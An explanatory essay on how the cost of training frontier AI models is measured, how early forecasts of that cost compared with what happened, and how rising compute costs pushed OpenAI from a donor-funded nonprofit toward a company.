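# How Mispredicting the Cost of Frontier AI Reshaped Safety-Oriented Institutions

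## What training a frontier model costs and how the cost is counted

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at the time of their release, and they usually took the most computing to make. Safety-oriented institutions are the labs, research groups, funders, evaluators and public bodies whose stated purpose includes making advanced AI safe. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build frontier models. Others study or test models, fund research or write rules. Many formed between 2015 and 2020, when most of their founders and funders expected frontier AI to cost far less than it did.

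The cost of training matters to these institutions because it determines who can build, study or test a frontier model. A university group that cannot afford to train one can study only what a company chooses to share, and an outside evaluator is in much the same position. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier training would soon need more money than any academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise. Belfield also saw a benefit for oversight, since a regulator would have only five to ten very large companies to watch.

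Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on its training data. A training run is one complete instance of this process, and the final training run produces the released model. Compute is the amount of calculation involved or, loosely, the chips that perform it. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. R&D compute is all the compute a developer uses to make models, including experiments, failed runs and the final run. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or do work.

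### Three prices for the same run

Suppose we know how many chips a run occupied and for how many hours. There are still three sensible answers to what it cost.

The easiest way to count the cost is the rental price, which is the number of chip-hours multiplied by what a cloud company charges per hour. The purchase price is the up-front cost of the whole cluster, meaning its chips, servers and network. But an owner still has the chips when the run ends, so it seems wrong to charge the whole purchase to one model. The amortised cost is the part of the hardware's value that the run used up, usually with electricity added.

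Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, worked out a formula for this last price. They assumed that AI hardware loses value as better hardware arrives, at a rate that leaves about 72% of the original value after a year. Then:

amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of the run × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss that goes with the 72%.

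### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is a good example because enough of its details are public. OpenAI's paper on it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives the compute count. The model has 174.6 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more, for a total of 6. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

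Converting the number of operations into hours requires a chip speed. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda, Li assumed 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second for the V100, the Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) that OpenAI used. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take 1.12 × 10^10 seconds on a single chip, or about 3.1 million GPU-hours. At Lambda's rate of $1.50 an hour, that costs about $4.7 million, which Li rounded down to the familiar figure of $4.6 million.

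Li's number was a theoretical speed, which Li got by doubling the V100's rating for more precise arithmetic. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives OpenAI's measurement of the actual speed, 2.46 × 10^13 operations per second, and reports that the run took 10,000 V100s 14.8 days. That is 3.55 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at the same hourly rate, so Li's estimate was slightly optimistic but otherwise good.

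Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute where most of Cottier's co-authors worked, lists GPT-3 at only $2 million. The FLOP count is the same, so nearly all of the gap must come from the price of a chip-hour. Cottier and colleagues priced a V100 at $11,458. Multiplying by 1.69 for its share of the server and by 1.23 for the network brings that to about $23,800. By their dating rules, the chips were about 1.7 years old when training began in early 2020, and so worth about $13,700 each. For 3.55 million chip-hours, the formula gives $1.8 million, and electricity adds perhaps another $100,000. A chip-hour therefore cost an owner about 50 cents, when Lambda was charging $1.50.

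That extra dollar includes the cloud company's profit and real costs that the amortised method leaves out, such as the building and the people who maintain the machines. The method also counts only the hours a run used, so it leaves out the time chips sit idle between jobs, the cost of which a cloud company has to recover.

| How the run is priced | What the price covers | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised | Value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity | About $2 million |
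| Cloud rental | Chip-hours at $1.50 each | $4.7 million at the theoretical speed, $5.3 million at the measured one |
| Up-front purchase | 10,000 chips with servers and network | About $240 million |

For GPT-3, the purchase price is more than a hundred times the amortised cost. Cottier and colleagues found a much smaller ratio for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at $800 million against $40 million. The ratio depends largely on how long a training run lasts, and GPT-3's lasted barely two weeks.

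The relevant cost figure depends on what an institution wants to do. A research group that wants to repeat GPT-3 once, and knows exactly how, would pay roughly the rental price. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier needs its own cluster or a partner that owns one, as OpenAI had in Microsoft. Someone could have predicted GPT-3's amortised cost exactly and still badly misjudged how much capital an institution would need to train it.

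All these estimates are imprecise. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times their amortised figures. They could check the method against very few known costs. One was for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Meta logged 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. For that run, the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method gave $0.7 million, about a third of the recorded cost.

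### How fast the price has risen

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They estimated the cost of each final training run from historical hardware prices and fitted a trend line. The amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gave a factor of 2.5, so the choice of method hardly affects the growth rate, although it greatly changes the estimated cost of a run. Excluding models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess, raised the factor to about 3. If the main trend continued, a frontier training run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

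"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates that, on average, AI chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run, other server components 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy 9%. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the paper also estimates the full cost of development, including staff. Researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of that total, including their equity. Hardware accounted for 47–64%, including 9–13 percentage points for networking, and energy for 2–6%. The staff figures are the least certain because they rely on contributor lists and assumptions about how much time each person gave and what they earned.

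The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a higher figure, with training costs growing 3.5 times a year. It does not explain how that rate was derived, and another Epoch AI page still gives 2.4, so any explanation of the difference is partly a reconstruction. Most likely, the two rates cover different periods and kinds of models. The 2.4 trend runs from 2016 to 2023 and includes image and game-playing models, while the newer page is mostly about frontier language models, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49 times a year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, which is close to the published 3.5.

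Two estimates from Epoch AI allow a rough test of these growth rates. Epoch puts GPT-4 at $40 million in March 2023 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at $500 million in July 2025, which is roughly threefold growth a year. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4 would have reached about $300 million by then, and growth of 3.5 times about $730 million. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the older rate of 2.4 is now too low for the largest runs. Over five years, costs would grow 80-fold at the older rate and 525-fold at 3.5 times a year.

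### Why the same ability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Training a model of a given quality is nonetheless getting cheaper quickly. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with the cost of matching it today. According to figures reproduced by Willison (2026), the original training run used 32 TPUs for a week and cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time. Karpathy could now beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests by training a model for three hours on eight modern GPUs, for about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year for seven years.

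The price of running models has fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks and found that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI gives a far wider range, a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of performance. The estimates vary too much to quote a single rate, but they all show prices falling.

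Spending still rises because developers put the savings into larger models. They have little choice if they want to stay ahead. Epoch AI found that abilities which appear at the frontier reach models small enough to run on a personal computer in under a year, so a company that stops improving its models soon finds equivalents available almost free. Demand also raises total spending, since use is growing faster than the cost of compute falls, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

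Better chips alone would let an institution on a fixed budget train with about 1.49 times as much compute each year, but the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of 5. The institution can afford larger training runs each year, yet the ratio of frontier compute to its own still grows by a factor of more than 3 annually.

### What the final run leaves out

Nearly all the figures so far cover only the cost of a model's final training run, the part outsiders can estimate most easily. Before that run, a developer also pays for smaller experiments, failed runs, synthetic training data and models that are never released. Patterson and colleagues warned as early as 2021 that the final run does not reflect the total cost.

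Estimates differ on how much the cost of the final training run leaves out. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with 2.2 as the middle value. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found much larger multiples. They compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs made up 9.6% of the spending, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

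The two results conflict less than they seem to. Cottier and colleagues asked what it takes to develop one model, and drew on evidence from GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on R&D compute in a year, including basic research that led to no product. They also counted in dollars, which gives experiments more weight because they tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Exploration may also have grown since 2020. Either way, someone who budgets for a frontier lab from the price of a final run will underestimate the total, quite possibly by a factor of ten.

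A developer's total spending on R&D compute can rise while its final training runs get smaller. Epoch AI estimated that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

Inference and staff come on top of this. Epoch AI has broken down spending in 2025 for the three developers with usable data:

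| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted under staff | 27% | 15% |

R&D compute is the largest item in every column. That is unusual for companies that use AI. Patterson and colleagues cited an Nvidia estimate that inference made up 80–90% of machine-learning work. The Chinese figures come from the companies' published accounts. Anthropic's come from press reports of the company's projections, so they are less reliable, though they look about right. Sacra, a private-company research firm, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The breakdown implies $6.8 billion for the full year,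 which is plausible for a fast-growing company.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 cannot be split in the same way. The journalist Ed Zitron made them public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to the summary in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13 billion, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute alone, according to Epoch AI. That is about 25,000 times the amortised cost of training GPT-3.

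## What forecasters published between 2015 and 2020, and how it turned out

The best-known public forecasts of what frontier AI would cost date from 2018 and 2020, when OpenAI and DeepMind had already been hiring for years. Most of these forecasts were too high, whereas private budgets from the period, such as those in OpenAI's emails, were too low. The founders who wrote the early budgets had no trend line to work from, while the people who published forecasts mostly started from a very steep one.

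### OpenAI's trend line

The steep trend line came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher and now Anthropic's chief executive, estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet (2012) to DeepMind's Go-playing AlphaGo Zero (2017). They counted the operations when a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' rated speed, assuming that a GPU reaches a third of that speed in practice. For AlexNet, the two methods agree to within 10%.

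AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is 18 doublings in roughly five years, or one every 3.4 months, which is growth of about 11.5 times per year. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, compute would have grown sevenfold over the same period.

Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs in less than a week, while a later Google project that searched for good network designs used 800 GPUs for four weeks. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually end this growth. But the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

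The trend had more or less stopped already. GPT-3, which OpenAI published two years later, took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied more than 130 times as much. A 2021 note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found a similar shortfall over a longer period. Compute for the largest known runs had doubled less than once in three years, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth later picked up again but never kept to the old pace for long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts average growth for notable models since 2010 at 4.1 times a year.

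### Two objections from 2018

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out what OpenAI's trend would cost. The compute in the largest experiment was growing tenfold about every 0.97 years. Meanwhile the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on whether one trusted the long-run record or the recent one. The cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's formula contains a slip, because it subtracts a yearly rate from a number of years. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3, which only strengthens the argument.)

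Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. If the trend continued, a single experiment would cost $200 billion in five to six years. That was about 1% of US GDP, roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, and a company that put that much into one experiment could keep up with the trend for only 3.5 to 4.5 years. Even if specialised chips made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last only three or four years longer.

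Carey estimated that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years." Carey called this a bold prediction, and Brockman's prediction failed. At Epoch AI's growth rates of 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, a $200 billion training run would arrive between 2030 and 2032, not in 2023 or 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects a $200 billion machine for 2030, but that figure is the purchase price of the hardware, not the cost of a training run.

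In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's figures could just as well suggest that very capable AI was far off as that it was near, which was how many readers had taken them. If compute had grown faster than people realised, then the progress of the previous six years had required more compute than they thought, and each unit of compute had contributed less. Since compute could not keep growing that fast, progress should soon slow down.

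People usually read such numbers this way in other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but develop new drugs at a constant rate, people don't treat the spending as good news. Garfinkel allowed that AI might be different but wanted the reasons spelled out. One possible reason was that machines become able to do much of what people do once they have about as much computing power as a brain. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make every step of this threshold argument convincing.

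Garfinkel gave no figures to score. Compute growth slowed as expected, but the expected slowdown in progress did not follow. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade to larger scale, so the added compute contributed a good deal.

### Cotra's spending path

The most detailed forecast of spending came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based her estimates of the compute required on several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. To turn compute into a date, she also had to forecast hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the most anyone would spend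 on a single training run.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning on spending. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which meant spending would double about every six months. She thought companies were excited enough about deep learning to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced little more than promising research results.

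She based her estimate for 2040 on what a company could raise. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as high. If one of them borrowed 10–50% of its market value, it would have another $100–500 billion. A whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run, so she estimated $100 billion for the run itself. Beyond that, she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, so the cap would grow with the economy.

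Cotra's forecast for 2025, made five years ahead, was fairly close. She predicted a $1 billion training run, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million. Her nearer-term forecasts were worse. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost $2 million or $5 million, depending on the method used to estimate it. Her forecasts included unreleased models, so they could still be correct if someone completed a larger run that isn't publicly known.

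The growth she forecast after 2025 already looks too slow. Her forecast rises from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, a factor of about 1.36 a year, and spending in 2026 shows no sign of slowing that sharply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026), compute spending is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Those figures cover whole companies, so spending on single training runs could be growing more slowly.

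### Forecasts made after GPT-3

Two later forecasts are useful for comparison because they missed in opposite directions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in which about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted the compute cost of the largest AI experiment. According to Hadshar, their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024, with spending then doubling only every 8.4 years.

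Many forecasters in the tournament applied a modest multiplier to the current cost, which they put at about $10 million. They also argued that easy money was ending, that training text was running short and that recent spending might have been for status. One team cited Carey's article as evidence that the trend could not last. That was a fair reading of Carey, but costs could still rise after elevenfold growth in compute ended. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 at an amortised cost of about $40 million, which exceeded the forecast before the tournament closed on 31 October.

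Amodei, by then running Anthropic, expected far higher costs. In a 2023 interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said the most expensive models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024 and several billion, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025. Fortune (2024) reported a similar remark from August 2023.

The dates in Amodei's forecasts soon began to change. In an April 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, summarised by The Decoder, he expected costs of $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Later that year, ITPro reported that he expected costs to reach $10 billion and $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". By the end of 2024, according to the Marketing AI Institute, he had become more cautious, estimating about $1 billion for current runs and a few billion in the following year.

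Grok 4's amortised cost of $500 million is a twentieth of the $10 billion that Amodei thought possible for 2025. Part of the gap may come from how he counted costs, since he put 2023 models at $100 million, while GPT-4's amortised cost is $40 million. If his method always gives 2.5 times the amortised cost, Grok 4 would cost $1.25 billion by his count. His $10 billion figure would then be eight times too high, and "several billion" perhaps two or three times too high.

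The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. If training costs grew 2.4 to 3.5 times a year from Grok 4's, a run would cost $1.7–3 billion by December. Anthropic's spending suggests a similar range. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. If three-fifths of this went to R&D compute, as in 2025, and final runs took 10–23% of that share, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, all of Anthropic's final runs for a year would cost $2.4–5.5 billion. A single $10 billion run in 2026 therefore looks unlikely.

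### The scores

The table compares each forecast with the best available estimate. Carey's $200 billion figure applied only if OpenAI's trend continued, which Carey did not expect. The figure for the end of 2024 is interpolated between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Costs are amortised unless the table gives a range.

| Forecast | Quantity | Expected | Observed | Error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Yearly growth in compute of the largest runs | 11.5 times | 4.1 times | 2.8 too high, every year |
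| OpenAI, 2018, extended to May 2020 | Largest run relative to AlphaGo Zero | Over 130 times | 2 times | About 70 too high |
| Carey, 2018, if the trend held | Yearly growth in cost of the largest experiment | 5.2–7.7 times | 2.4 times | 2.2–3.2 too high, every year |
| Carey, 2018, if the trend held | Largest experiment in 2023–24 | $200 billion | About $40 million | About 5,000 too high |
| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run by the end of 2020 | $20 million | $2–5 million | 4–10 too high |
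| Cotra, 2020 | Largest run by 2025 | $1 billion | $500 million | 2 too high |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Largest run by the end of 2024 | $35 million | About $280 million | 8 too low |
| Amodei, 2023 | Largest run in 2025 | Several billion to $10 billion | $500 million | 6–20 too high, taking "several" as three |

### Four different mistakes

A forecaster can misjudge how much one training run costs, how fast that cost grows, how much investors will pay, or how much the extra compute helps. These mistakes have very different consequences, and forecasters who got one of these estimates right often got another wrong.

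The cost of a training run was hard to establish even after the run had finished. Carey had two sources for AlphaGo Zero's cost. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, though other projects shared it. Renting the same chips from Google at the public price would also have cost $35 million, but Carey thought Google's internal price was about a tenth of that, which gave $3 million for the final run. In 2022 Cotra noted that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, that newer chips gave 2 to 3 times as much compute per dollar, and that developers now used about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Together, those corrections cut the cost of a given amount of compute by a factor of 6 to 14.

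A mistake of that kind stays the same size from year to year, while a mistake about growth compounds. At the rate Cottier and colleagues found, 2.4 times a year, costs rise about 6,300-fold in ten years (2.4^10). Someone who expected costs to double every year would have predicted a 1,024-fold rise, which is too low by a factor of about six. A charity whose budget grew by 20% a year, which is fast for a charity, would end the decade with six times as much money but able to buy only about a thousandth as many frontier runs. Projected back at 2.4 times a year, Grok 4's $500 million in 2025 corresponds to about $80,000 in 2015, which a donor could easily have paid.

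The growth rate is still uncertain. Compounded over ten years, the 90% range around the estimate of 2.4-fold a year gives total growth of about 1,000-fold to 42,000-fold. An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, was about 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude).

A trend in cost continues only as long as investors are willing to pay. Carey assumed that no private company could spend more on one experiment than the research budget of Amazon or Google, about $20 billion each. Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, now spends about twice that on compute each year, though this covers all its work rather than one experiment. Cotra's reasoning from cash reserves and borrowing power held up better, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her spending forecast as close to correct.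 The superforecasters' largest mistake was to assume that spending in 2022 was excessive and that companies would soon cut it.

### What the scaling laws changed

Whether investors should pay for more compute depends on how much it improves performance, which nobody could quantify in 2018. OpenAI wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many domains, but its trend line ran from an image classifier to a Go program, and no common scale measures both. The trend therefore didn't rule out Garfinkel's argument that the returns had been poor.

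In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, among them Amodei, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When they used compute efficiently, the loss followed a simple curve across more than seven orders of magnitude:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. The returns therefore diminish steeply, as Garfinkel suspected, but they do so predictably. A lab can run cheap experiments, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a run a hundred times larger before paying for it. In May, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 extended the curve by another two orders of magnitude and found only small deviations. In October,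 Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues reported similar curves for images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*.

After these papers, a large training run was much less of a gamble for anyone who believed the curves. The bills would keep rising, though, because on the same curves each further 11% cut in loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Nobody could read off the curves which loss would produce a model that writes working software, or what customers would pay for it, so investors still had to guess. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (April 2020) was already confident, arguing that because language technology has great economic value, "no cost is too high in pursuit of good performance".

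Cotra knew the scaling results but underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, so she misjudged what a dollar of compute would buy. She expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Astral Codex Ten, relying on Epoch AI's data, puts the actual factor at 3. Over five years the two rates differ by a factor of about 65, far more than her error on spending. According to the retrospective, this input caused most of the error in her forecast, which had put the median date for transformative AI around 2050.

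It may also explain how Amodei could say, in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, even though his 2023 cost forecasts had been several times too high. Developers may have got the progress he expected from cheaper final training runs, with better algorithms and more spending on experiments making up the difference.

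### What people could have known at the time

By the end of 2015, anyone who did the arithmetic could have seen how fast training compute was growing. OpenAI later estimated that AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days of compute in 2012 and that Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, took 0.30 in December 2015. That is a 52-fold increase in three years, or 3.7 times a year, which is closer to the long-run rate of 4.1 than to the 11.5 that OpenAI found in 2018. But two points picked in hindsight prove little, and forecasters had hardly any reason to look, because Deep Speech 2 needed only 16 graphics cards for five days by the same estimates.

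Carey found the flaw in the 2018 trend within two months, using a few lines of arithmetic, and OpenAI had conceded the principle in its own post. It was harder to say what would replace the trend. Lohn and Musser warned in *AI and Compute*, a later Georgetown University paper, that growth in compute could not last and might already be slowing. That was true of the old trend, but a reader who took it to mean that training would stay affordable would have made the same mistake as the superforecasters.

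Cotra's error about algorithms was also easy to spot, because she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that compute needs halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers had been able to optimise for that one narrow test. Astral Codex Ten credits two readers with noticing the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast relied on a single paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research and had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly guessed that progress would be faster.

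By late 2020, a safety-oriented institution could find a serious forecast of a billion-dollar training run in Cotra's report, and anyone could have checked her reasoning about spending against companies' published accounts. But she had circulated the report as a draft. In the release post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as very much in flux and asked people not to share the key graphics widely, partly because the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's official view. Amodei, one of her two technical advisers, left OpenAI a few months later and co-founded Anthropic.

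## OpenAI: from a donor-funded nonprofit to a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to be funded by donations. They drew up their first budgets more than two years before OpenAI published its trend line for training compute. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Investors now value the company that grew out of the nonprofit at $852 billion. OpenAI attributes the change to the cost of compute. Elon Musk, one of the founders, left in 2018 and sued in 2024, arguing that the others had enriched themselves at a charity's expense.

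Much of the evidence is public only because of that dispute. OpenAI released many early emails in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) and *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), and parts of Greg Brockman's 2017 journal in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). It chose these documents while fighting Musk in court and blacked out some passages, so its commentary on them calls for caution. The emails are better evidence because they were written years before anyone sued.

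### From $100 million to "billions per year"

At the end of 2015, Brockman and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless, so he urged them to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover any shortfall. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or about $135 million in all. Musk puts his share at $38 million. The original $100 million plan was therefore a decent forecast of donations, while the announced $1 billion was about seven times too high. Neither figure seems to have come from an estimate of what AGI would cost.

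In February 2016 Musk asked in an email why researchers were taking so long to work out how to build AI. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He wrote that large clusters of computers were well worth having, but "they play a less important role". He acknowledged that computers might also be too slow, but thought nobody could tell. If Sutskever was right, OpenAI's main expense would be salaries, and $100 million would cover many of them.

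He changed his mind within 17 months, largely because of OpenAI's work on a program to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five battle each other. OpenAI had started with a simplified version for two players. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that every experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even with a very small neural network. The full game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

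He also explained why this mattered beyond Dota. Until recently, a big cluster had only let a lab run more experiments at once. He thought this helped little, so a university group could compete with Google. But several groups had now learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on a single experiment, and the smallest cluster a lab needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

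A month later he proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which he said would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. By his estimate, the research group Google Brain had about 100,000. He said spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, but that he had reason to believe AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

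Sutskever did not show how he reached $10 billion, but in the same email he expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster each year for the next four to five years, an improvement of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Epoch AI puts the recent improvement in performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year, which is only about sevenfold over five years. Speed and performance per dollar are different measures, but the gap is so large that optimism about chips probably explains much of his error. OpenAI spent more than $10 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and 2025 alone, and in October 2025 its chair, Taylor, still wrote of AGI as something yet to arrive (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025).

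By November 2017 Brockman was writing in his journal of an upper bound of $150 million for 2018 and $10 billion in the long run. The 2018 figure alone was more than all the donations the nonprofit would ever receive. In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, Musk wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

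Musk was right about the scale of spending but expected it too early. OpenAI trained GPT-3 a little over a year later, and renting the chips for the final run would have cost about $5 million. Its yearly compute bill probably did not reach billions until several years after that. The bill has since far exceeded any figure in the emails. Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, up from roughly $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026).

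That is growth of about 1,700 times in nine years, or 2.3 times a year. Cottier and colleagues found almost the same rate, 2.4, for the cost of final training runs, although OpenAI's bill also covers serving its users. One year's compute now costs five times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost in total. The $135 million donated to the nonprofit would pay for about one day of OpenAI's current compute.

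### The options the founders considered

Sutskever's budget led to a discussion of OpenAI's legal form. On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever sent it, Brockman met Musk and reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed three steps: a research nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit making AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown later date.

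The simplest alternative was to ask donors for more, but Musk considered this hopeless. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation that November, Musk complained that he had expected to be one donor among many and had ended up giving 70% of the cash. He also said that people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing, and that any donor who saw the figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills". But in January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people he was talking to had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Other donors ended up giving twice as much as Musk, so they must have contributed a good deal after he complained, but they gave tens of millions of dollars when the founders were looking for billions.

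OpenAI also considered merging with Cerebras, a start-up designing an AI chip. Sutskever believed that exclusive access to the design, if it worked, would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone else. A merger could have made compute cheaper, but someone would still have had to pay for the chips and the buildings to house them. By September Sutskever and Brockman expected Musk to make any purchase of Cerebras through Tesla, his car company, and objected that Tesla had a duty to maximise returns for its shareholders. Cerebras does not appear in the later published emails.

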